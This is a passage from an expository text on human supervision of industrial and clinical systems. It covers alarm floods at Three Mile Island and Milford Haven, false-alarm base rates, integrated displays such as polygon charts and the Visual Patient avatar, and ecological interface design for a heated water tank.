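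Low expectancy causes trouble even in a good layout. The pilot in icy cloud rarely checks the control wheel for this reason, which saves effort on almost every flight but means the pilot will notice a problem later when the wheel is the best clue. The model can reveal this weakness before the cockpit is built. Steelman, McCarley and colleagues (2017), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, argue that such models can narrow the range of layouts a designer must consider. The designer still has to supply the values, and the value of a reading can change within seconds because it depends on context.

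### Alarm floods at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

An alarm makes a reading stand out when it matters, so the supervisor need not keep checking it. This works well for one fault at a time. But a serious fault usually pushes many readings past their limits, and each may have its own alarm. Woods and colleagues quote a flight controller who recalled that, after lightning struck the Apollo 12 spacecraft, all the alarm lights came on and were "absolutely no help at all".

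On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The President's Commission found that over 100 alarms went off early in the accident and that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The computer printer that recorded the alarms fell far behind events and at one point jammed, losing part of the record.

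A shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission that, even before the accident, he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit on the panel. If 52 were lit that morning and another 100 came on, about a third of the lit alarms would have been unrelated to the accident. Burns and Roe, the plant's architect-engineer, had recognised the danger of too many alarms during design but had not resolved it. Operators also testified that a maintenance tag had covered an indicator light for one of the emergency water valves.

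A better alarm system would not have solved everything. The light for the relief valve showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They believed the system held too much water and cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the supply alone. The operators had trouble locating other indications of the leak, but the misleading light, inadequate procedures and deficient training also hampered them.

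The accident at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 involved a newer kind of control room. An electrical storm disturbed the plant that morning, and operators spent about five hours trying to stabilise it. One control valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind the valve and overflowed into the pipework leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas. A pipe broke, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded.

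*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the official investigation by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. It concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also reports that the control panel graphics lacked the necessary overviews of the process. With an overview, the operators might have seen that more liquid was entering part of the plant than leaving it. Instead, they had to look for this on individual screens while alarms kept interrupting them.

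The control room at Three Mile Island made an open valve seem closed, and the one at Milford Haven made a closed valve seem open. In both rooms, the evidence that contradicted this was elsewhere, among alarms that were mostly triggered by consequences of the underlying problem.

### Why most alarms can be false even when the detector is good

An alarm flood occurs when too many alarms sound at once. Quiet periods pose a different problem because real faults are rare. Suppose a detector makes 10,000 checks, and a fault is present in 10 of them. The detector catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong.

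The detector finds 9.9 of the 10 faults on average. It also gives 99.9 false alarms, because 1% of the other 9,990 checks is 99.9. The supervisor therefore receives about 110 alarms, and the chance that any one of them is real is:

9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

Detecting every fault would barely help, because only 10 of about 110 alarms, or 9%, would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the proportion of real alarms to about 50%. But engineers usually make that cut by raising the alarm threshold, which tends to make the system miss more real faults.

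Adding a second sensor can also reduce false alarms. The system would catch 98% of faults if both sensors had the same error rates, their errors were independent, and an alarm sounded only when both detected a fault. Both would give a false alarm together on only one check in 10,000. The supervisor would then get about 10.8 alarms, of which 9.8, or 91%, would be real. In practice the gain is smaller, because a power cut or a loose pipe can cause errors in both sensors at once.

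The share of hospital monitor alarms that are false is close to the result of the first calculation. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, had specialists check 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms from intensive care patients. About 89% were false. People who receive many false alarms tend to respond to fewer alarms, and more slowly, which is called the cry-wolf effect. The same arithmetic applies to other requests for attention that are seldom important, such as routine approval requests from AI agents.

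Checking alarms can be worthwhile even when only 9% of them are real. At that rate, the loss a check could prevent must outweigh the effort of checking by more than about 11 to 1. A five-second check for a possible explosion easily meets that threshold, but a check that requires opening four screens while other work waits may not. Placing the evidence beside the alarm makes checking easier, so a mediocre detector becomes more useful even though its error rates stay the same.

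### How many alarms an operator can handle

IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, concluded from Milford Haven that engineers should document the response each alarm requires and limit the number of alarms to what the operator can effectively monitor. Engineers can therefore replace an alarm with a log entry if nobody can say what the operator should do in response to it.

EEMUA 191, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association's guide to alarm systems, contains the most widely used figures for alarm rates. In steady operation, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. After a major disturbance, an operator should be able to manage up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes, but more than 100 is definitely excessive. Under the American standard ISA-18.2, an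 alarm flood similarly begins when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The rate at Milford Haven was equivalent to 250 in ten minutes.

These figures rest more on industrial experience than on controlled experiments. They also reflect only the number of alarms, not how hard each one is to deal with. An operator might deal with ten familiar alarms in a minute but need half an hour for a single unfamiliar one. The daily average is a particularly weak test on its own. A plant could meet a target of one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, even if 100 of them arrived together.

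### Grouping and suppressing alarms

Better engineering alone can fix some alarms. If a tank has a limit of 80 degrees and its temperature wavers between 79.8 and 80.2, a simple alarm will keep switching on and off. Engineers can stop this "chattering" by letting the alarm clear only when the temperature falls below, say, 78. They can also disable a low-flow alarm while its pump is deliberately off, which builds some context into the alarm, as the Apollo controllers did with their rules for computer codes.

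Grouping combines the alarms that result from a single fault. When a pump stops, the flow drops, the pressure falls and a tank downstream begins to empty. The system can show one message about the pump and list the other three beneath it. The operator has less to read and also learns how the alarms are connected. But the engineer has to get the cause right. If a leak emptied the tank while the pump happened to be off, the system would list the evidence of the leak as an effect of the pump stopping.

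A monitoring system can produce many unnecessary alarms. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen and colleagues, 2014) describes a Boston hospital ward where many heart-rate alarms sounded briefly and then reset themselves. The staff widened the default limits and removed this self-resetting level for several alarms. The remaining alarms required a nurse to respond. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967, and the hospital reported no harm from missed events. The trial covered only one ward for six weeks, so it is stronger evidence that the changes reduced noise than that they were safe for patients with rare emergencies.

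Suppressing alarms can also hide the only one that matters. In August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill while approaching the airport on Guam, killing 228 people. A computer on the ground was meant to warn air traffic controllers when an aircraft flew too low. The Federal Aviation Administration had switched off these warnings for almost the whole area around the airport because of too many nuisance alarms. US accident investigators calculated that, without this change, the system would have alerted the controller about a minute before impact, and they named the change as a contributing factor.

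Before the crash, the drop in alarms would have looked like an improvement. A fairer test would replay past emergencies, and some invented ones, and check that the alarms people need still reach them. Moving a suppressed alarm to a less prominent place is also safer than deleting it. The naval display that dimmed less threatening aircraft followed this approach. An alarm system might show how many alarms are suppressed, let the supervisor open a list of them in one step, and return to normal automatically when the reason for the suppression ends.

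### Staged warnings and event displays

An ordinary alarm gives the same signal for weak and strong evidence, whereas a staged warning starts mild and intensifies as the evidence or the danger grows. With the two sensors described earlier, the system could sound a red warning when both detect a fault and show an amber light when only one does. In 10,000 checks, the supervisor would get about 11 red warnings, most of them indicating real faults, and about 198 amber lights, of which an average of 0.2 would indicate a real fault.

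The amber lights are worth keeping even though 99.9% of them are false. The true ones indicate 0.2 faults, which is 2% of all the faults present, and no red warning would reveal them. If the light stays on the display without any sound, an operator who already suspects a problem can see that one sensor also indicates a fault.

*Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction* (Lee, Hoffman and Hayes, 2004) compared two types of warning in a driving simulator. Some drivers had a single collision alert, and others had one that grew stronger as the danger increased. The graded alert gave drivers a larger safety margin and led to fewer inappropriate reactions to nuisance warnings. However, a driver only needs to look up and brake, while a plant operator may have to choose among many actions. Early warning is also less useful when a fault jumps straight to the dangerous stage.

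An event display could place alarms along a time axis, with a row for each part of the plant. The supervisor could then see, for example, that trouble began at valve X and reached the reservoir four minutes later. The usual alarm list puts the newest message at the top. If its first page held 30 lines and alarms arrived at the Milford Haven rate, each message would disappear from that page after 72 seconds. The supervisor would soon lose sight of the first alarm in a flood, which is often the best clue to its cause.

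Smallman and St. John tested a related idea on naval displays with a tool called CHEX ("change history explicit"), which automatically listed significant changes in the aircraft on the map, such as a turn towards the ship. Users could sort the list by aircraft or by time. People using the tool detected changes faster and missed fewer than people who had only the map. Like other software that selects data, CHEX depended on its designers' rules about what counted as significant.

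## Integrating data: displays that show relationships at a glance

Even with all the right readings in view, a supervisor may have to combine them mentally, holding one value in working memory while reading the next. An interruption can make them lose the result. A display can reduce this work by drawing the relationship between the readings. A simple example is the sloping line that would spare a docking supervisor two steps of arithmetic. A cockpit's moving map is a richer example, showing position, heading and route in one picture.

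### Deciding which readings to put together

The best-known design rule for integrating data is the proximity compatibility principle, under which closeness on the display should match closeness in the task. Readings are close in the task when the supervisor has to combine them in one mental operation, and close on the display when they share a place, a colour or a form. Readings that people combine therefore belong together on the display, and readings that people use singly should stay apart. The psychologist Christopher Wickens stated the principle in 1987, and *The Proximity Compatibility Principle* (Wickens and Carswell, 1995) developed it and reviewed the evidence.

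In some cooling systems, a pump sends water from a tank to machinery, and the water then returns to the tank. The outward and return flows should be about equal, and a lasting difference suggests a leak. If a display prints the two flows side by side, the operator doesn't have to remember them but still has to subtract one from the other. A display could instead draw each flow as a dot on the same vertical scale and join the dots with a line. The line is level when the flows match and slopes when they differ, so the operator can see a difference without doing the subtraction.

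Colour can link readings that have to be displayed apart. If two flow readings are blue and everything else is grey, the operator finds the pair quickly but still has to compare them.

Designers can easily forget the other half of the principle, that joining all the values in a display would slow down tasks that need only one of them. An engineer who wants only the pump's speed for an hourly log has to pick it out from the neighbouring values, which is harder when they are close by, have the same colour or form part of the same figure.

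Many readings are used both on their own and in combination with others. The pressure in the cooling pipes matters on its own when it nears the limit the pipes can bear, and in combination with the flows during a leak. The principle provides no formula for weighing one use against the other. It also depends on a list of the readings each task combines, and no such list will cover every fault.

### Features that belong to no single reading

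The slope of the line between the two flows is an emergent feature, a visible property that graphical elements have together but not individually. Woods and colleagues illustrate the general idea with the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson's remark that "the plot is not another detail in the story". People see such features without working them out, so a display that has them can replace mental arithmetic.

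The terms "object display" and "configural display" overlap. An object display maps several readings onto parts of a single figure, such as a polygon or a drawing of a human body. In a configural display, elements combine into emergent features that correspond to relationships in the data, but the elements may remain separate. For example, a row of eight dials would be a configural display if each were rotated so that its needle pointed straight up in normal operation. One tilted needle would break the alignment, and each dial would still have its own scale.

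An emergent feature helps only if it corresponds to something in the process. *Graphical Interfaces to Complex Systems*, a 1992 conference abstract, judges a graphic by whether its geometric constraints reflect the functional constraints of the process. In the cooling loop, the functional constraint is that water that goes out must come back, and the level line is its geometric counterpart. Some designers go further and derive whole displays from physical laws.

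### Eight readings as a table and as a polygon

Suppose the cooling loop now has eight readings and a controller that adds water when the tank runs low. A leak has started, and the controller is replacing some of the lost water.

| Reading | Value | Normal range | Length of spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added water (litres a minute) | 18 | 0–20 | 1.4 |
| Tank level (%) | 44 | 40–80 | 0.6 |
| Pressure (bar) | 4.2 | 4–6 | 0.6 |
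| Return flow (litres a minute) | 184 | 180–220 | 0.6 |
| Outward flow (litres a minute) | 200 | 180–220 | 1.0 |
| Outward temperature (°C) | 35 | 30–40 | 1.0 |
| Return temperature (°C) | 60 | 50–70 | 1.0 |
| Pump speed (turns a minute) | 1,500 | 1,400–1,600 | 1.0 |

An operator who has only the values and ranges must make eight comparisons, and finds every reading within range. The leak shows up in the relationships between readings. The return flow is 16 litres a minute lower than the outgoing flow, and the tank is low even though the controller is adding more water than usual. Eight readings form 28 possible pairs, and an operator who doesn't suspect a leak has little reason to check them.

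A polygon display draws the readings as eight spokes from a common centre, 45 degrees apart, and joins their tips. The last column of the table gives the length of each spoke, L, from the formula

L = 1 + (x − m)/w

where x is the reading, m is the middle of its normal range and w is the width of that range. A reading in the middle of its range has a spoke of length 1, whatever its units. At the lower limit the length is 0.5, and at the upper limit it is 1.5. When all eight readings are in the middle of their ranges, the tips form a regular octagon.

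During the leak, one corner moves out to 1.4, the three corners beside it move in to 0.6, and the other four do not move. The operator sees an octagon with a spike and a dent next to it. No reading has crossed a limit, but the shape is visibly asymmetric, and an operator who has seen it in training may recognise a leak straight away.

The polygon shows that the pressure is lower than usual, but nobody could read 4.2 bar from it. If all eight readings rose together in proportion to their ranges, the octagon would grow but stay regular, so an operator watching for lost symmetry could miss the change. A faint outline of the normal octagon would make the growth easier to notice.

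The order of the spokes also affects the shape a fault produces. The polygon's eight sides join only 8 of the 28 pairs of readings. In the table's order, the four affected readings are next to each other, so the leak makes one compact distortion. If affected and unaffected readings alternated, the same leak would produce a ragged star. The designer has to choose from 2,520 possible orders, counting rotated and mirrored versions as one, before knowing which faults will occur.

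Scaling has a similar effect. If the pressure spoke started at zero and ran to 10 bar, the fall from 5 to 4.2 bar would shorten it by 16% instead of 40%, and the dent would be easy to overlook. Lengthening every spoke by 25%, however, enlarges the polygon's area by 56%, so a viewer who judges by overall size will overestimate the change.

### Drawing the patient

Patient monitors usually give each sensor its own number or wave. *Avatar-based versus conventional patient monitoring with distant vision* points out that care providers then have to process, integrate and interpret each vital sign separately. Some readings can be told apart only by their labels, such as a pulse of 94 and an oxygen saturation of 94%.

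The anaesthetist David Tscholl and his colleagues at University Hospital Zurich developed an object display called the Visual Patient, which draws 11 vital signs as one animated person. *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology* (Tscholl, Rössler and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The avatar's body pulses slowly, normally or fast according to the patient's heart rate and expands further when blood pressure is high. The skin turns purple when the blood carries too little oxygen. The lungs move with the patient's breathing and give off a cloud whose size depends on the exhaled carbon dioxide. Software sorts each vital sign into a few states, typically too low, normal and too high, before drawing it.

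The first comparison appeared in *Using an animated patient avatar to improve perception of vital sign information* (2018). Thirty-two anaesthesia professionals watched the same scenarios on the avatar and on a conventional monitor, for three or ten seconds at a time, and then recalled the state of each vital sign. They got a median of 9 right with the avatar and 5 with the monitor, and they got more right after three seconds with the avatar than after ten seconds with the monitor. They also rated their workload lower with the avatar, at 60 compared with 76 on a standard questionnaire.

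The scoring suited the avatar because participants had to classify each vital sign as too low, safe or too high. The avatar displays those categories directly, whereas people using the monitor had to compare each number with a range they remembered. The trial is good evidence that a graphic can replace this kind of comparison, but weaker evidence about integration, because a participant could score full marks by remembering 11 separate facts.

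In one later experiment, 30 participants kept their eyes on an animated cat while a patient display ran 45 degrees to the side, and one vital sign became abnormal after five seconds. Twenty-eight did better with the avatar, probably because colour and movement are visible at an angle where digits are unreadable. In another, 38 participants did mental arithmetic during half the scenarios. The arithmetic lowered their scores on both displays, but they remembered more with the avatar, with or without the arithmetic.

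An experiment with six patients on one screen suggests that the avatar's advantage over the conventional display is mostly speed. Participants had to recall the vital signs of the two patients in a critical condition. After viewing the screen for ten seconds, they recalled a median of 11 vital signs with the avatar and 7 with the conventional display. After thirty seconds, there was no significant difference. The shorter exposure may be closer to normal work, since the 2020 review by Tscholl and colleagues cites observations that anaesthetists look at their monitors for one or two seconds at a time.

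Bergauer, Braun and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to intensive care in *Avatar-based patient monitoring improves information transfer, diagnostic confidence and reduces perceived workload*. Fifty clinicians from five centres had a 25% higher rate of correct answers with the avatar and were more confident in their diagnoses.

A simulation in Zurich came closer to testing integration. *User Perceptions of Different Vital Signs Monitor Modalities During High-Fidelity Simulation* reports that 104 care providers took part in 52 teams. The teams handled ten-minute anaesthesia emergencies using a conventional monitor, the avatar alone or a split screen with both. Naming the cause of an emergency usually requires several vital signs, so it measures integration better than recall does. At any given moment, teams with only the avatar were about 78% more likely to name the correct cause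 than teams with the conventional monitor (95% confidence interval 13% to 181%).

The main measure was how soon the teams carried out critical tasks, and the avatar did not clearly improve it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a new display if its rate of task completion was unlikely to be more than 10% below that of the conventional display. The split screen met this criterion, with an estimated ratio of 1.13 and an interval from 0.96 to 1.33. The avatar alone had a ratio of 0.98, but the result was inconclusive because its interval extended down to 0.83, below the 0.90 limit. Perceived workload did not differ between the displays, unlike in the short recall tests.

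Hospitals have since started to use the avatar with real patients. University Hospital Zurich lists Bonn, Heidelberg and New York-Presbyterian among the users, and one of the developers says that more than half of the staff surveyed after three months had been in situations where it helped. *The Visual Patient Avatar for Intensive Care Monitoring* (Tscholl, Flint and colleagues, 2026), a review that has not yet passed peer review, reports that clinical users mainly favour the split screen. This makes the simulation results harder to apply, because the avatar had a clear advantage in naming the cause when shown on its own, while the split screen was shown only to be no worse than the conventional monitor.

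The 2026 review found no study that demonstrated better outcomes for patients. Tramontana, Rulli and colleagues, who are not part of the Zurich group, reviewed 14 studies of the avatar in *Visual avatar to increase situational awareness in anaesthesia* (2025) and report that most took place in simulated settings with volunteers. A study at the Zurich and New York hospitals should give the first measurements from routine care. According to its protocol, *Effects of Philips Visual Patient Avatar on vital sign deviations*, the researchers plan to compare how long patients' vital signs stayed outside set limits, and how many alarms sounded, before and after the avatar was introduced. They had analysed none of the data when they submitted the protocol, and they acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison cannot establish cause.

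### Reading one value from a combined display

Critics often object that integrated graphics make single values slower to read. The avatar can hide exact values entirely. If the upper limit for the pulse is 100, pulses of 105 and 170 look the same, though a doctor might treat them very differently. Early users complained that exact values were missing. The version in the first trials also could not show trends, so a slow decline within the normal range was invisible.

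The usual reply is that designers can add the numbers to the graphic. In *Graphical Displays*, Bennett and Flach (1992) asked whether one format can support both integrated tasks, which depend on relationships among many variables, and focused tasks, which depend on a single variable. They reviewed basic research on attention and laboratory comparisons of display formats. The principles of configurality, which describe how parts combine into a larger pattern, supported the possibility that one format could do both, and the laboratory results did not rule it out.

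The conclusion is only that doing both is "not ruled out", so a designer still has to show that a particular display does both. Bennett and Flach also warn against judging a display by its visual features alone. The operator's task is to find a leak or keep a patient stable, and a shape that people perceive quickly does not help if it corresponds to nothing the operator needs to know.

The simplest addition to the polygon is to print each value at the outer end of its spoke. The number then stays in one place, where the operator can learn to find it, while the corner moves. A number beside the corner would be closer to the point it describes, but the operator would have to search for it every time the shape changed. The numbers should be legible but inconspicuous, because large, bright ones would compete with the outline.

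A split screen is a less thorough combination, because people have to look back and forth between the two halves. Tramontana and colleagues report that participants in the Zurich simulation looked less at the avatar half than at the conventional half. Usability ratings were lower than for the conventional monitor, by about 7 points for the split screen and 23 for the avatar alone. Habit may explain much of this, since the participants had used conventional monitors for years and the avatar hardly at all. But staff in any hospital that installs the avatar will have the same habit, and the avatar will save them little work if they seldom look at it.

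### Patterns that mean nothing

People see shapes whether or not the designer meant anything by them. Woods and colleagues note that viewers always experience all the visual attributes of an object, so an operator can't see the polygon's spokes without also seeing its outline. The outline may lean to one side or look like an arrow only because of how the designer ordered the spokes.

Harmless variation also produces patterns. If each reading in a healthy cooling loop varies slightly around the middle of its range, independently of the others and as often above as below, all 256 combinations of above and below are equally likely. Of these, 125 have at least three neighbouring spokes that are all shorter than normal, so the polygon would have a dent in about half of all glances. In one glance in 16, all four readings involved in the leak would differ from normal in the same directions as in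 a real leak.

Most of these dents would be shallow, and an experienced operator would probably learn to ignore them, but someone who already suspected a leak might take one as confirmation. The designer could keep the octagon regular until a reading had moved some distance from the middle, but this would also delay the warning of a real fault. If the octagon stayed regular whenever all readings were within their normal ranges, the leak in the table would not show at all. The avatar's categories have this drawback. If the limits for pulse are 60 and 100, a climb from 62 to 98 does not change the drawing.

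Viewers can also misinterpret a feature that the designer intended. An early version of the avatar turned vivid blue when oxygen was low, and several participants thought the patient was cold, so the developers changed the colour to purple. They found the problem by asking 150 anaesthesia professionals, over three versions, to interpret random combinations of the avatar's states. They kept revising the drawing until agreement on every state exceeded 94%.

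That procedure checks whether people read each element as intended, but not whether they infer a diagnosis from a combination of elements that doesn't support one. Designers could test for that by mixing recordings of normal operation with recordings of real faults, asking operators what is happening in each, and counting how often they diagnose a fault that isn't there.

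## Interpreting data: displays built on how the process works

An operator may see that two readings no longer match without knowing what this means for the plant. Training helps with faults that somebody has already encountered or anticipated. With a new kind of fault, the operator has to reason from how the process works. Ecological interface design is a method for building displays that support this reasoning. The designer first analyses what constrains the process, including physical laws, equipment limits and the plant's purposes, and then shows those constraints on the screen.

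*Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) sets out the theory behind the method. The word "ecological" comes from a school of psychology that studies living things together with their surroundings. Designers using the method likewise consider the work and the worker together. They work out how to describe the complexity of the process and how to present it in a way that suits human perception and thought.

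### A fault as a broken constraint

Vicente and Rasmussen sort events by how new they are. Operators meet familiar events often and have the skills to handle them. Other events are rare, but designers have foreseen them and supplied a procedure or an automatic response. The rest are new to both operators and designers, and Vicente and Rasmussen consider these the main cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. Rasmussen's laboratory at Risø in Denmark had reached a similar view in the 1960s, after reviewing 29 serious cases in the nuclear industry and 100 air transport accidents.

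Vicente and Rasmussen choose what to display based on how a system normally works. While it works properly, its variables obey relationships that follow from how and why engineers built it. A fault breaks at least one of these relationships, so an operator who can see the break can detect the fault even if nobody anticipated its cause. Designers commonly chose what to display by listing possible faults and asking what an operator would need to diagnose each one, a method that cannot cover faults missing from the list.

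An operator can tell whether a relationship still holds only if the display shows every variable in it. Nobody knows beforehand which relationship will break, so the display also has to include every relationship that matters to the system's goals. That requirement is demanding, and meeting it still leaves some faults invisible. If a chemical contaminates a water tank, the tank may go on filling and heating as it should, and a display of water and heat will look normal.

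### Five levels of description for a tank with a heater

The abstraction hierarchy is the tool for finding the constraints, and it describes one system at several levels, from its purposes down to its physical parts. Vicente and Rasmussen give five levels that have proved useful for industrial processes, but other kinds of work may need a different number.

One example is a tank that supplies warm water to a factory. Cold water enters at 15 °C through an inlet valve, an electric heater keeps the tank at 35 °C, and the water leaves through an outlet valve.

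| Level | What it describes | The tank |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Supply 6 litres a minute at 35 °C |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | The water entering, stored and leaving must balance, and so must the heat |
| Generalised function | The basic functions that serve the purpose | Filling, storing, heating and delivering water |
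| Physical function | Components, their characteristics and connections | Two valves, a 12-kilowatt heater and a tank with a base of half a square metre |
| Physical form | What the parts look like and where they are | An upright steel tank in the basement, with the inlet valve behind it |

Every row describes the whole tank. Moving up a row shows why something is there, and moving down shows how the system achieves it. The heater is there to heat the water, heating keeps the energy in balance, and that balance keeps the supply at 35 °C.

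These means-ends links can shorten a search. If the water is too cold, the operator can start from the heat balance, find that too little heat is entering, and check the heater and its electricity supply without examining the outlet valve. Vicente and Rasmussen give the example of a technician who traces a television's fault to the power supply and then looks only at the components connected to it. A hierarchy based on location would be less useful, because knowing that a fault is in the basement rules out few of the tank's functions.

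There is some evidence that people think this way. Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies of chess players, computer programmers, repair technicians and nuclear plant operators in which researchers could map people's problem solving onto such a hierarchy. Most participants began with a broad view of the problem and gradually moved to the details. However, fitting a flexible scheme to what people said, after they said it, is a fairly lenient test, and Vicente and Rasmussen leave it to future research to establish whether experts' knowledge has this structure.

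The analysis also takes effort. One tank needs five descriptions and at least two balances, and a power station has thousands of connected parts. Each display suits a single process. Vicente and Rasmussen regard this as an opportunity, because operators use the same display for years and can become expert at reading it. But it also means that engineers can seldom reuse the whole analysis at another plant.

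### Finding a leak from the mass balance

Water does not appear or vanish inside the tank. If V is the volume of water, the volume changes at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow:

dV/dt = Q_in − Q_out

Suppose the tank has a base of half a square metre, the inflow meter reads 8 litres a minute and the outflow meter reads 6. The tank should gain 2 litres a minute, which would raise the level by 4 millimetres a minute. Over the last ten minutes the level gauge should have risen by 4 centimetres, but it has not moved. None of the three readings would be alarming alone, but together they are inconsistent. Either 2 litres a minute are leaving by some other route, or a sensor is wrong.

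A designer could draw the inflow as a bar along the top of a picture of the tank and the outflow as a bar along the bottom. Both bars start at the left edge, and a line joins their right ends. The line is vertical when the flows are equal. When more water enters than leaves, the line leans to the right at the top, and the level drawn between the bars should be rising. A small arrow beside the level shows how fast it is actually moving.

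In the cooling loop discussed earlier, any lasting slope in the line between the flows suggested a leak. But the tank's line can slope harmlessly, because the tank can fill or empty. The sign of trouble is a sloping line beside a steady level. This combination is an emergent feature that matches the mass balance.

The graphic does not reveal which cause is the right one, but the heat balance supplies further evidence. If the water in the tank is well mixed and little heat escapes through the walls, the power needed to keep its temperature steady is

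P = c × Q_in × (T − T_in)

where c is the heat needed to warm a litre of water by one degree, about 4.19 kilojoules, and the two temperatures are those of the tank and the incoming water. Warming 8 litres a minute by 20 degrees takes about 11.2 kilowatts, while 6 litres a minute takes 8.4. A heater running at 8.4 kilowatts would therefore suggest that only 6 litres a minute are coming in and that the inflow meter is reading too high.

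An operator could learn more by shutting the valves for a minute or two with the heater off. Here is what each cause would produce, assuming that a leak keeps running at the same rate:

| Cause | Heater power before the test | Level gauge with only the inlet shut | Level gauge with both valves shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tank leaks 2 litres a minute | 11.2 kW | Falls 16 mm a minute | Falls 4 mm a minute |
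| The inflow meter reads 2 litres too high | 8.4 kW | Falls 12 mm a minute | Steady |
| The outflow meter reads 2 litres too low | 11.2 kW | Falls 16 mm a minute | Steady |
| The level gauge is stuck | 11.2 kW | Steady | Steady |

No single column separates all four causes, but the three together do. The test interrupts the supply of warm water, so the operator would want to check the heater power first. Looking under the tank for a puddle might be quicker than either the test or the power check, which is one reason the hierarchy includes where things are as well as what they do.

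### When a sensor is wrong or missing

The tank's display relies on comparing measurements, so its quality depends on the sensors. One experiment compared an ecological display with a conventional piping-and-instrumentation diagram, which shows the plant's pipes and components. When the instruments were as good as the task could require, people diagnosed failures best with the ecological display. When the instruments were only just adequate, performance fell with both displays, but much further with the ecological one. People then did slightly worse with the ecological display than with the diagram, though the difference was not statistically significant.

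A display can hide a fault when a calculated value stands in for a missing sensor. Suppose the tank has no outflow meter and the designer calculates the outflow from the mass balance. With 8 litres a minute coming in and a steady level, the calculated outflow is also 8, so the line on the display stands upright even if 2 of those litres are leaking out. A value calculated from a constraint cannot be used to check that constraint. Vicente and Rasmussen point out that mathematical techniques can sometimes supply a variable that no sensor measures, which can be useful for control, but the display should at least mark such a value as calculated.

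Small measurement errors can also hide a fault. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that sensors are noisy and that engineers never know the exact model of a process, so even a plant with no fault will deviate a little from its expected behaviour. Suppose each of the tank's flow meters can be out by 0.2 litres a minute and each reading of the level by 1 millimetre. Over one minute, these errors could together produce an apparent loss of up to 1.4 litres a minute. Over ten minutes the limit drops to 0.5, because the error in the level is spread over a longer time. It never drops below 0.4, because the flow meters' errors don't shrink with time. The operator could be confident about a leak of 2 litres a minute almost at once, but might never detect one of 0.3.

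An ecological display should keep the raw readings beside the shapes drawn from them, because experts tend to go back to the raw figures when they doubt their data. An operator who sees the figures 8 and 6 next to the leaning line can compare them with yesterday's log or a portable meter. *Ecological interface design*, a study of air traffic control, also raises the problem of incorrect sensor information and examines the effect of drawing the means-ends links explicitly. These links could help a controller trace a suspicious shape back to the data behind it.

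### Skill, rules and knowledge

Rasmussen distinguished three ways in which people control what they do, and an operator may use all of them on the same tank.

*Skill-based behaviour* runs smoothly without deliberate thought, as when an experienced operator eases the inlet valve open to bring the level up to a mark. *Rule-based behaviour* links a familiar cue to an action, for example opening the inlet when the level is low. *Knowledge-based behaviour* is reasoning from an understanding of the process, as when an operator works out that 2 litres a minute must be going somewhere.

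Skill and rules are fast and take little effort, but they depend on familiar situations. Reasoning can deal with new situations but is slow and prone to error. Vicente and Rasmussen illustrate these errors with an early experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik. People who judged a size by eye were rarely exactly right but always close. People who calculated it were exactly right more often, but the standard deviation of their answers was more than ten times as large, because a slip in a calculation can put the answer far from the truth.

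People also tend to rely on what they see even when the display gives them little reason to. In a 1981 study by Erik Hollnagel, control engineers often treated a process as though it were laid out like the picture on their screen, and disregarded functions that the picture did not show. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation because the engineers were trained.

In the Three Mile Island accident, operators kept relying on a familiar cue after it stopped being valid. They judged how much water the reactor's cooling system held from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to it. This worked as long as the system was in its usual state. Once the cooling water began to boil and pockets of steam formed, the level no longer reflected the amount of water in the system. The operators inferred that the pressurizer held a lot of water when it was mainly full of steam.

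Vicente and Rasmussen want a display that never forces people to reason harder than the task requires but supports reasoning when they need it. They propose a principle for each kind of behaviour:

- **For skill**, operators should act directly on objects in the display, and small visual features should combine into larger ones in the same way that small movements combine into a practised routine.
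- **For rules**, each constraint on the process should have its own consistent visual cue.
- **For knowledge**, the display should show the abstraction hierarchy, so that operators have an external mental model to reason with.

Much of the method's appeal comes from its principle for rules. The rule "If the line leans and the level is still, something is wrong" is as easy to apply as any other, but because it follows from the mass balance, it also holds for faults that nobody has seen. At Three Mile Island, operators would have needed a cue that the cooling water had reached boiling conditions. Vicente and Rasmussen mention an overview display by L. Beltracchi that fits this aim. It plots a nuclear plant's heat cycle by temperature and entropy, the quantities engineers use to describe such cycles.

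People's readiness to trust a picture also creates a risk for ecological displays. In an experiment by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, people estimated the chances of various failures from a diagram of possible causes. When the researchers left some causes out of the diagram, both technical experts and novices largely ignored the missing causes. In a later study of management decisions, people given a deliberately incomplete decision diagram did worse than people given no diagram.

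Vicente and Rasmussen use these results to argue for complete displays, but the results are equally evidence against a display whose designer misunderstood the process. If the designer of the tank's display forgot an overflow pipe, the mass balance would appear to fail every time the tank overflowed, and operators might look for a leak. Vicente and Rasmussen accept that the method will succeed only as far as designers understand what they are building.

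### Tests with a simulated process

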